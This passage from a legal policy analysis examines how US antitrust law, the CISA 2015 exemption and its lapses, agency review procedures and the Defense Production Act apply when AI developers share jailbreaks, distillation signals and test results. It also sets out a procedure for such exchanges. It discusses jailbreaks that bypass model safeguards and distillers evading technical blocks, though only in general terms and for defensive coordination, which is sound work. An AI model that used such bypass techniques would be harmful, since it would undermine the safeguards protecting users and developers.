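A jailbreak that produces malware is a closer case. The developer can argue that other developers need to know about the jailbreak to stop criminals from producing more malware, and the exemption covers preventing threats as well as responding to them. The argument is strongest if an attacker has already used the jailbreak. If the developer's own testers found it, a plaintiff could call the link to any real attack speculative.

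Congress also excluded actions that solely break a consumer's terms of service or licence. A subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot to write explicit fiction has probably broken only those terms, so details of the incident might not qualify for the exemption. The exclusion is less of a problem when a user jailbreaks a chatbot to steal data, because the user has done much more than break a contract.

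#### Distillation

One argument for treating distillation as a cybersecurity threat is that the companies that do it often hide who they are, and developers detect them much as they would detect hackers. Schnabel and Crane quote a list of useful information from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The list includes account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, which are prompts converted into digital fingerprints. The 2014 statement gives similar examples of threat information, such as file hashes and the addresses attackers send email from.

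Distillation is difficult to fit within the exemption because a distiller doesn't break into a server or copy the weights, and receives only answers that the developer sells to any customer. The developer would have to argue that the model's abilities are confidential information, and that extracting them by deception is an unauthorised attempt to obtain it. The exclusion for consumer terms may not defeat this argument, since a distiller may have bought access under a business contract or used stolen payment cards. A developer has a better case for sharing a technique that distillers use to get past a technical block than for sharing distillers' names, which a plaintiff could call a customer list.

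Schnabel and Crane conclude that the 2015 law does not cover the current risks from AI. That is too broad, because stolen weights and intrusions easily fit the law's definitions. Their conclusion is fair for biological risks, and it is a reasonable caution about distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's members have been reluctant to discuss countermeasures, which suggests that their lawyers don't consider the exemption safe to rely on.

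#### Test results

A test result on biological weapons is outside the exemption, even though it may concern a far greater danger than a stolen password does. Results on hacking ability are harder to classify. If a developer's model finds a flaw in a widely used web browser, the flaw is a security vulnerability, and the developer can share it with competitors whose staff use the browser. However, the model's overall score on a hacking test does not identify any particular vulnerability, and competitors can use it to judge how good the product is.

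A single safety report may contain both exempt and non-exempt information. Developers can send the two parts separately, so that a dispute over a test score does not extend to a warning about an attack. For the non-exempt part, they can still rely on the rule of reason, and on the NCRPA if the work qualifies as a joint venture.

### Whether the law is in force

Congress enacted the law for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The dates in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, and the official record of the latest extension.

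| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force |

The law is in force in early December 2026. Section 2011 of a funding bill, H.R. 6500, most recently extended it from 30 September 2026 to 11 December, according to the Congressional Record. The President signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

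On 8 December the House introduced a funding bill that would extend the law again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Business groups want a ten-year renewal as part of the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate committee responsible for the law, who insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

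### What happens in a lapse

Exchanges made before a lapse stay protected. Under the U.S. Code, the law continues to apply to actions it authorised before it expired, and to information that companies obtained through those actions. If a developer warns a competitor on 10 December 2026 about an intrusion and a customer sues over the warning in 2028, the exemption still applies. The competitor can also keep using the information to protect its systems.

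It is less clear whether the competitor could pass the same warning to a third company during a lapse. The competitor could argue that the law still governs the information because the warning arrived before the lapse. A plaintiff would reply that passing it on is a new action, taken when no exemption existed. The safer course is to treat anything sent during a lapse as unprotected.

Congress can restore the exemption retroactively after a lapse. The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date. On that view, a warning a company sent in October 2025 is now protected, although the company could not have known then that it would be. A company that shares information during a future lapse would run the risk that Congress does not do the same again.

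Sharing information while the 2015 law has lapsed is not illegal in itself. Companies are then in roughly the position they were in after the 2014 statement, with a strong argument under the rule of reason but no exemption. An exchange between AI developers should therefore have rules that would satisfy a court even without the 2015 law.

### Whether companies shared more after 2015

There is little evidence on how much difference the law has made. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* describes it as the legal foundation many organisations relied on for a decade. But there appear to be no public figures comparing how much companies shared with one another before and after 2015. Even if sharing grew, the law might not be the cause, because cyberattacks were also becoming more common and more sophisticated.

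Industry groups have warned that companies would disclose fewer threats if the law expired, and federal officials have said that a lapse would disrupt real-time sharing, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The industry groups have an interest in keeping their members' protection. The six-week lapse in 2025 could have tested these predictions, but no published figures appear to show whether companies shared less during it.

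## Getting the government's view or involvement beforehand

Developers who want to share information that the 2015 cybersecurity sharing law does not cover, such as the results of a biological-risk test, can approach the government first. They can ask one of the agencies for its view of their plan, do the work inside a government research programme, or seek official approval for an agreement. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these routes leave more room for joint safety work than the public debate over an exemption suggests. But most are slow, and few offer any protection against a private suit.

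### Business review letters

In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's proposed conduct. The department issued more than 150 of these letters between 1991 and 2021, then let the programme lapse, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). The firm reports that Dina Kallay, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, announced the programme's return in a speech on 8 July 2026 and gave companies an "open invitation" to apply. The speech's prepared text, *The Innovation Dance*, does not mention the letters, so Kallay probably made the announcement off script.

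Companies start by sending the Department of Justice a written request. The department's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* requires the request to concern proposed conduct, so the Frontier Model Forum could not use it to get approval for an exchange that is already running. The Forum could ask about extending the exchange, such as a plan to share signs of distillation. Only companies that join the request can rely on the answer, so it would not apply to a start-up that joined the exchange a year later.

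The companies must disclose everything relevant, including any oral understandings. For an information exchange, the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what to send:

- who will take part, for what purpose, and how they will pass the information on
- a sample of all the information, with its age and level of detail
- a description of the market, including how companies set prices and what is already public
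- the competitors who will not take part, and how important they are
- the ten largest customers for the products concerned, and roughly how much they buy
- safeguards to keep one company's information from its competitors
- the expected benefits
- draft agreements, and all documents on whether the exchange is legal or how it would affect competition

Some of this material is more sensitive than anything the developers plan to exchange. They should not show each other their customer lists while preparing a joint request, but each could ask to send its list to the department separately. The sample jailbreak could be one that every member has already fixed.

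If the companies send all this at the start, the department will try to answer within 60 to 90 days, though it says this is not a deadline. Morrison Foerster says the wait is usually three to six months and warns that staff shortages may now make it longer.

The department can state its intentions, decline to answer, or take some other position. A favourable letter typically says the department has "no present intention" to sue. A large market share does not rule out such a letter. In January 2013 the department gave one to a fuel company and an aviation company whose joint venture would be the only provider of flight support at a Connecticut airport.

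The letter states the Department of Justice's intentions on the day it is signed, and the department can change its mind. In 2020, for example, it updated a 2015 letter to the standards body IEEE because it no longer agreed with parts of its earlier analysis of patent licensing. When companies have disclosed everything, the department has never brought a criminal case after stating that it did not intend to act, so the risk of prosecution is very low. But the letter does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general, customers or courts, although a judge might find its reasoning persuasive.

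The department also publishes the request and its answer as soon as it replies, and the supporting material within 30 days. Companies can ask it to withhold particular documents for a limited time, and it decides whether they have shown good cause, such as that disclosure would harm their dealings with customers or competitors. Developers should therefore describe the kind of model they want to test and leave out the name and launch date of any real one. They can withdraw a request at any time, but the department may keep the documents and use them in an investigation. The Department of Justice updated its page for the rule, *28 CFR Section 50.6*, on 22 September 2026, so applicants should check the current wording.

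#### Two letters on cyber threats

The closest precedents for an AI exchange are two favourable Justice Department letters on cybersecurity. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit electricity research group, asked the department about a programme in which power companies would tell each other about threats to their systems and ways to prevent them. The companies promised not to discuss prices or recommend particular suppliers. The department said that it did not intend to challenge the programme, and that consumers could benefit if the programme made security cheaper.

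The department sent the second letter to the security company CyberPoint International in October 2014, six months after its general statement on cybersecurity. The company's platform, TruSTAR, would let members report attacks anonymously and share ways to fix the damage. Members would not exchange information about prices, costs or output. The department again said it did not intend to sue.

Both letters support the case for sharing jailbreaks, because developers would likewise share technical details of an attack and leave out commercial information. Like the 2014 statement, they give much less support for sharing test results on unreleased models.

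### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC has a similar process for issuing advisory opinions. Companies write to the commission's secretary, identify themselves, and describe the conduct they plan. The commission does not answer hypothetical questions. It also ordinarily refuses if it is already investigating the same conduct, or if it could not give an informed answer without extensive investigation or testing. A request about the terms of an information exchange is therefore more likely to get an answer than one that requires the FTC to decide how dangerous a model is.

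Either the FTC's commissioners or their staff can answer a request for an opinion. The commissioners take questions that are new and substantial, or of significant public interest, and an exchange among leading AI developers could well qualify. Their opinion protects a company more than a staff opinion, which leaves the commission free to sue. The commissioners can withdraw their opinion, but the FTC will not then act against a company for what it did in good faith while relying on that opinion, provided the company disclosed all the facts and stops promptly.

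The FTC publishes its advisory opinions, though it can withhold confidential material. It has no fixed deadline for issuing them, and they don't bind the Justice Department or private plaintiffs. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, so developers who fear prosecution have more reason to ask it for a business review letter. Those who mainly fear that an agency will change its position may prefer an opinion from the FTC's commissioners.

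### Whether the answers come too late

In Just Security, Schnabel and Crane write that both procedures often take months, which is too slow when companies need to act urgently. They are clearly right when the information concerns a single threat, because a developer that finds a working jailbreak cannot wait months to warn its competitors.

But the agencies have answered much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 they promised to respond to requests about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The Antitrust Division issued three favourable letters in less than two months, according to the law firm Lathrop Gage. The first went to medical distributors working with the government to get masks and other protective equipment to hospitals. The Department of Justice's *Business Reviews*, an index page from 2020, also lists an expedited procedure for hurricanes.

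The long waits are therefore partly a matter of priorities, and the agencies could offer AI developers a faster procedure, though they do not appear to have done so. The pandemic procedure is an imperfect comparison, because the seven days began only when the agencies had all the information they needed. The division also issued only nine letters in 2020, and it would need more staff to handle a steady flow of AI requests at that speed.

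Even a seven-day wait would be too long for many jailbreaks. Developers can avoid the wait by asking the department once, in advance, about the rules of a standing exchange. If the department doesn't object to the rules, a researcher who follows them can send a warning within minutes. Like a contract signed beforehand, this helps only companies that can plan ahead.

Officials may welcome such a request. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said enforcers need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

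### The guidelines of 2000

Companies can avoid asking for individual advice if the agencies have published general guidance that fits their plans. Between April 2000 and December 2024, they could consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines explained how the agencies assessed joint projects, and set out two "safety zones" in which the agencies would ordinarily not bring a case.

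The general zone covered competitors with a combined share of no more than 20% of each market their project might affect. It excluded agreements illegal per se, agreements the agencies would challenge without a detailed market study, and projects that amounted to mergers, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*.

The leading AI developers would rarely have qualified. Suppose four companies have 35%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales of the most capable models. Any two of them together have more than 20%, whereas two start-ups with 3% each would have qualified. The larger companies could have argued for a broader market that includes cheaper models, but the agencies might have rejected that argument.

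The zone for research applied, regardless of market share, if at least three other independent research efforts had the specialised resources and the incentive to do closely similar work. Two developers studying jailbreaks could probably have met this condition by citing other developers and perhaps universities. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had wanted to study dangerous capabilities in their unreleased models, they would have needed to find three comparable efforts outside the group. SpaceXAI and some Chinese developers are candidates, but the agencies might have doubted that all of them had both the resources and the incentive.

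The research zone also covered only harm to competition in research. If two large developers learned each other's launch plans during a joint project, the agencies could still have challenged the project for its effect on competition in chatbot sales.

#### Why the agencies withdrew them

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 and offered no replacement. They argued that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes, and that the guidelines did not deal with rapidly changing technologies such as AI. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented, warning that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". The agencies left the 2014 cybersecurity statement in place.

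The International Center for Law & Economics replies that the zones never gave anyone immunity and only described how the agencies would use their limited resources. This answers the objection about the statutes well, but it also shows that the largest AI developers lost little, since they were mostly outside the zones and the zones had never bound private plaintiffs. They mainly lost an official explanation of how the agencies would analyse a joint project.

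The agencies had already withdrawn a set of statements on health care in 2023. One statement contained a safety zone for exchanging prices and costs. It applied only if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined figures from at least five providers, with no provider accounting for more than a quarter of it. A respondent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wrote that lawyers in many industries had relied on this statement for nearly three decades. AI developers could have followed it for a survey of safety spending, but not for exchanging jailbreaks, which they need to share in much less than three months.

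### The inquiry of 2026

On 23 February 2026 the agencies, now under new leadership, asked the public what fresh guidance should contain. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* mentions information sharing and pricing algorithms as possible topics. It gave a comment deadline of 24 April, although some organisations' comments are dated 21 May.

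Many of the comments were about AI safety. Just Security lists RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Law Reform Institute among those who asked for guidance on it. The commenters disagreed about which kinds of work and which companies the guidance should protect.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked for safe harbours for both security and safety. It argued that the 2014 statement deals with technical details such as threat signatures but does not adequately cover jailbreaks or data poisoning. It also wanted to protect work on models that give false answers or whose behaviour drifts over time. To prevent abuse, it endorsed limits proposed by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel. Companies would lose protection if they agreed on prices or output, shut out others without a technical or investment-based reason, or exchanged sensitive information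 that the project did not need. A comment from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, lists safety testing among four kinds of AI collaboration that need clearer rules.

Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) proposed safe harbours for evaluating models and for sharing information about misuse, but not for companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. The venture capital firm argues that large companies can afford lawyers to study each project, while start-ups may have to give theirs up. The firm invests in start-ups, so it would benefit from a rule that favoured them over their largest competitors.

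Its proposal has some logic, because collusion does more damage when the participants control most of the market. But the largest developers are often the first to discover dangerous capabilities and serious misuse, so a rule that excluded them would leave out some of the most valuable exchanges. The firm's other distinction, between kinds of information, is more useful for safety work. The firm would treat exchanges of future prices, output and innovation plans as highly suspect, and exchanges of information about vulnerabilities as ordinarily harmless. If the agencies relied mainly on that distinction, large developers could share a jailbreak but would still have to justify sharing a test result that revealed their next product.

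The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to restore the 20% zone and raise the limit to 25% for research. It also suggests a two-year grace period for collaborations that grow beyond the limit. Even at 25%, no pair that includes either of the two largest developers in the four-developer example above would qualify. The centre's separate proposal for a safe harbour on cyber threat information would help them more.

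EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) asked the agencies to limit the personal data that collaborating companies share to what is reasonably necessary, an issue the other comments largely neglected. EPIC did not discuss AI safety, but its proposal would matter for lists of abusive accounts, which may include people a developer has wrongly accused.

The agencies were still working on the update on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. They do not appear to have published new guidelines or any statement on AI safety by early December. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, still treats it as an open question whether safety cooperation between AI companies fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies.

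New guidance could make in-house lawyers much more willing to approve an exchange, because they would know what the agencies consider acceptable, but a customer could still sue.

### Research with the NIST AI Consortium

Developers can also work together in a government-run project. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, leads a consortium that develops ways to measure what AI systems do. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST renamed it and revised its research aims in May 2026 (NIST, 2026).

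An organisation applies by sending a letter describing the expertise, data or models it can contribute. NIST expects to review applications about twice a year, so a developer could wait roughly six months for a review. Successful applicants sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside organisations. Organisations that cannot legally sign one may be able to join under a different agreement.

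Federal law lets NIST protect members' trade secrets and keep some research results confidential for up to five years. A developer could therefore contribute to a test for dangerous capabilities without making the questions public, though it would still have to decide what the other members may see.

The research agreement does not give its members general immunity from antitrust law. If two members exchange launch dates at a consortium meeting, antitrust law applies to that exchange as it would anywhere else. Their research may still qualify for protection under the NCRPA, because they have a written contract and a research purpose.

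Having officials present is still useful because it makes a discussion less likely to stray into prices and makes it harder for a plaintiff to portray the project as a cover for collusion. But companies cannot treat official encouragement as permission. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price pointed out that federal officials knew about their buying programmes. The Supreme Court said that even if officials had known of the programmes and "winked at them or tacitly approved them", the companies would have had no immunity, because they needed approval in the form that Congress had laid down.

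### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress set out one form of government involvement in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure what it needs for national defence. The section lets companies make agreements that, as the Mercatus Center puts it, "normally would run afoul of antitrust statutes". Unlike much of the Act, it has no expiry date.

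The procedure is demanding:

1. The President, or a senior official acting for the President, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it.
2. With the Attorney General's approval, the official invites companies to develop an agreement. The government announces the meetings in advance, chairs them and keeps a full transcript. Anyone interested can normally attend, though officials can close a meeting to protect secrets.
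3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
4. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chair, and must find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement or with none at all.
5. The companies carry out the agreement under official supervision and keep records for inspection. It lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it.

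A company that follows the agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including private suits and claims under similar state laws. If the defence succeeds, the company owes no damages. However, it has to prove that it complied with the law and stayed within the agreement. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to break antitrust law. The defence does not apply in foreign courts.

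In May 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on an agreement to make and distribute medical supplies. The agreement took effect about three months later, on 17 August. AI developers should probably expect the procedure to take longer, because the agency was acting in a national emergency and already had rules for such agreements. Once an agreement is in force, developers could share warnings as quickly as its terms allow.

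The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. An exchange about AI-assisted attacks on the electricity grid or about biological weapons would fit this definition well, but a project to make chatbots more truthful probably would not.

Section 708 could also protect promises to act, which most other routes leave open to antitrust claims. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to review a new model before release, according to Just Security. A developer that offered 60 days on its own could lose customers to faster competitors. If all the leading developers agreed to offer 60 days, a plaintiff could call that an agreement to restrict output. An approved agreement under section 708 would give them a defence.

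No agreement of this kind appears to exist for AI developers, and they cannot create one without a willing official, who may be hard to find. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that seek both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### Lobbying together

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law or policy, even one that would harm their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against lorry companies. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials. Lawyers call this Noerr–Pennington immunity. Competitors don't have to apply for it, and it protects them from private suits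 as well as government ones.

AI developers can therefore write a joint letter asking Congress to require safety tests, delay the release of certain models, or exempt the developers from antitrust law. They do not have to show that their motives are pure. But three limits on this immunity matter to them.

This protection does not cover a sham, in which companies use a government process to harm a competitor and do not really want the result they ask for. For example, a company might file baseless objections to delay a competitor's permit. Kallay mentions the same exception for patent owners, whose lawsuits the Constitution otherwise generally protects from antitrust claims.

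The immunity for lobbying government also does not cover lobbying private bodies. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires recruited people to join a private standards association and vote against plastic tubing. The Supreme Court refused immunity because the association was not a government, even though many state and local governments routinely turned its code into law. Developers who pack a committee on AI safety standards would run the same risk, even if they expected Congress to adopt the standard.

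The most important limit is that competitors may not use a boycott to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. They wanted the city to change its law, but the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se. The lawyers imposed the restraint themselves, whereas in the railway case any restraint would have come from the laws the companies wanted. By the same reasoning, developers may jointly ask Congress to require a three-month delay before each release, but they may not jointly hold back their models until Congress acts.

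Developers also take on risk when they exchange information while preparing a joint proposal. They can discuss how long a safety test takes without disclosing when each of them plans to launch, and a court might not treat an exchange of launch dates as part of the lobbying.

### Choosing a route

Developers can combine these routes, for example by asking for a business review letter on the rules of an exchange and also filing an NCRPA notification to limit the damages a private plaintiff could recover. The 90 days for filing a notification start when they enter into the written agreement and do not pause while the department considers its answer. The simplest solution is to send the department a draft agreement and sign it after the department replies.

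| Route | If the matter is urgent | If the details must stay secret | If private suits are the main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Too slow for one threat, since it usually takes three to six months; suitable for the rules of a standing exchange | Poor: the request and answer become public, though the department may withhold some documents | No protection |
| FTC advisory opinion | Too slow for one threat, since it often takes months | Poor: the FTC publishes the opinion but can withhold confidential material | No protection |
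| New agency guidelines, if they appear | Good, because companies would not have to apply | Good, because companies would not have to file anything | No protection |
| NIST AI Consortium | Possible for existing members with a suitable project; a new member may wait months | Fairly good: the law protects trade secrets and some results | No protection of its own, though the NCRPA may apply |
| Section 708 agreement | Slow to set up, but quick to use once in force | Mixed: officials can close meetings but must keep records | A full defence for companies that follow the agreement |
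| Joint lobbying | Good, because companies need no approval | Fairly good for the discussions, although lobbying laws may require some disclosure | Immunity for the lobbying itself, but not for side agreements |

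## Running an exchange between AI developers

AI developers already exchange some safety information, such as jailbreaks, without an antitrust exemption. They seem to share much less about unreleased models or ways to stop distillation. Antitrust law is probably part of the reason, although most of the evidence comes from people who want clearer or looser rules. By agreeing on a procedure in advance, developers can lower their antitrust risk and let researchers send routine warnings without waiting for a lawyer.

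### What developers have shared

Before its members had a sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum passed on members' published findings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. This carried little antitrust risk because the findings were public.

The March 2025 agreement also covers unpublished information. Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. The information must fit one of the Forum's three categories: flaws in models, threats to models (including details of possible attackers and their methods), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

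In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no example of a finding about a dangerous capability, the most commercially sensitive of the agreement's three categories. It also gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often members warn one another.

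Members have also used the agreement to work on dual-use prompts, which are questions that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus infects cells might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Members developed test data and guidance on how models should respond. As with any shared safety method, each company needs to remain free to ignore the guidance.

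According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, most of the shared information is technical and does not concern individuals. It includes safety classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests or answers). It occasionally also includes users' prompts, the model's answers, online identifiers and the times of suspected misuse.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, looking for misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend) and a tendency to make up facts. Both companies described the exercise on their blogs on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

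In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says the companies announced the plan on 6 April and would report distillation attempts publicly. But Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026) attributes the information to people familiar with the matter, so there may have been no formal announcement. Neither account describes an agreement on which customers to refuse.

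By September, the same three companies had begun broader talks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that they had been working together on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). They plan to create a body that sets safety standards without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

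### How far antitrust law has held developers back

The most specific evidence of a deterrent comes from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who testified under oath to a House subcommittee in June 2026. He said that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The exchange appears in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). The testimony is consistent with the reports of joint detection work two months earlier, since members had apparently begun to discuss how to identify distillation.

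Antitrust lawyers would have good reason to stop at that point, because a plaintiff could call a joint response a boycott.

AI developers have described antitrust law as an obstacle. Felstead notes that Anthropic said clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards. In Just Security, Schnabel and Crane mention similar appeals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They add that developers' employees often blame in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns off the record, though outsiders cannot check those remarks.

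In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of competing developers without guidance or a safe harbour. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025 without either. The prediction may still have been partly right, because the members exchange information through a channel that the Forum maintains, which does not necessarily let any researcher call a counterpart at another company.

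Rivalry and secrecy could explain much of the same behaviour. A developer that reports a flaw shows competitors where its model is weak, and one that shares a safety method may lose an advantage. Schnabel and Crane concede that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, warned a Senate committee that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. Toner was concerned with what governments and the public need to know, but a company could use the same excuse with a competitor.

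The risk of federal enforcement also looked modest in early 2026. In March, Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, said that concentration in AI did not seem to be a problem and that enforcers should be wary of intervening, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But he was talking about the AI market in general, and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the White House's view.

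In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin making AI development safer. Constantin reports in *Sam Altman* (2026) that the main change Altman described was that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that a project is safe enough, before training runs it expects to make its models much more capable. OpenAI can do that alone, and Section 1 restricts only agreements, so the remark is weak evidence about whether developers need an exemption to work together. Lehane's comments are more relevant because they concerned work with competitors, which Lehane said did not require a waiver and compared to cooperation on airline safety.

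Distillation is the best case for telling whether antitrust law or commercial secrecy keeps developers from sharing information. If they share little about unreleased models, either could be the reason, because that information is both legally sensitive and commercially valuable. But every leading developer loses if foreign competitors copy its models, so they have a common interest in stopping distillation, and rivalry is a poor explanation for their failure to discuss countermeasures. Secrecy could still have played some part, since a developer that explains how someone copied its model also reveals how its defences failed.

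Other laws may also have contributed. In written testimony, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what companies can share under both export controls and antitrust law.

Most of the people who blame antitrust law have an interest in changing it. Meserole runs the Forum, which the largest developers support. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that the testimony would not advocate particular measures, but it did recommend clearer guidance, especially on distillation. Schnabel and Crane helped to develop the Schiff–Banks bill. The companies would benefit from an exemption even if the law had never stopped them from sharing anything, and they may find it more comfortable to blame the law than to admit their own reluctance to share.

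OpenAI also had a reason to play down the problem in September. If Lehane had said the company needed a waiver, people would have asked why it had already been working with its competitors for several weeks.

Antitrust concerns probably kept the Forum's members from discussing joint responses to distillation, and may have slowed or narrowed other work, such as tests on unreleased models. They did not prevent members from exchanging jailbreaks. Nobody has shown how much more developers would have shared if the law had been clearer. No developer appears to have published an example of a warning that a lawyer blocked, but this proves little, because companies normally keep legal advice confidential.

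### A working procedure

Schnabel and Crane point out that if a lawyer has to study every contact with a competitor, busy researchers may not bother to ask for permission. Developers can partly solve this problem by having lawyers approve the rules for the exchange once, at the beginning.

The Forum has published some of its rules but not a full procedure. The procedure described here combines those rules with precautions based on the court cases on information exchanges.

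**Purpose.** The companies start by writing down what the exchange is for, such as "finding and fixing ways to bypass the safeguards on AI models", as precisely as they would in an NCRPA notification. If they do file a notification, it should describe the same work. A narrow purpose also makes the exchange more useful. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague one can give participants too much low-value information while the people who most need a warning never receive it.

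**Topics.** The companies then agree on what researchers can share. For an exchange about jailbreaks, a one-page list might look like this:

| Share without asking | Ask a lawyer first | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and what it makes the model do | Details that identify a suspected attacker | Prices, costs and sales |
| The kind of safeguard that failed | Findings about an unreleased model | Launch dates and product plans |
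| A possible fix | Any information about a customer | Proposals to delay a model or refuse a customer |

Each company should name a few safety or security specialists to send and receive reports. Staff who set prices, sell products or plan launches should have no access. The Frontier Model Forum's privacy notice refers to designated personnel at its members. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, five of whom work on policy or responsible AI, but does not cover who attends technical meetings.

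This separation is hard to maintain perfectly, because safety specialists also advise their own companies on whether a model is ready to launch. A specialist who learns through the exchange that a competitor's new model failed a test can still tell executives how their company's model performed, but should not mention the competitor's result. In a ten-person start-up, the only safety researcher may also plan the product, so the start-up could ask an outside security contractor to receive reports and pass on only the fixes.

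**Intermediary.** A neutral organisation can check reports for commercial details, pass them on and keep the records, which leaves competitors' employees with less need to talk directly. The Forum does part of this job, with operating revenue of only $3 million in the 2025 financial year. But its members fund it and sit on its board, so an independent laboratory or security organisation would look more neutral to a court. An intermediary offers no protection by itself, because Agri Stats was also a third party.

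**Commercial details.** The sender removes anything a recipient doesn't need in order to understand or fix the problem, such as the code names of future models, customers' names, and the cost of a fix. The intermediary then checks for anything the sender missed. The sender should also remove personal information about anyone unconnected with the attack.

**Lawyers.** An antitrust lawyer should approve the agenda of every meeting between competitors and attend it. The lawyer needs authority to stop any discussion, including one that senior executives started. Routine written reports don't need a lawyer's approval if they contain only information from the first column of the table.

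**Records.** The intermediary keeps a copy of each report, with the time and a list of recipients. Each company separately records what it did in response and why. These notes could help the company show years later that it made its own decisions.

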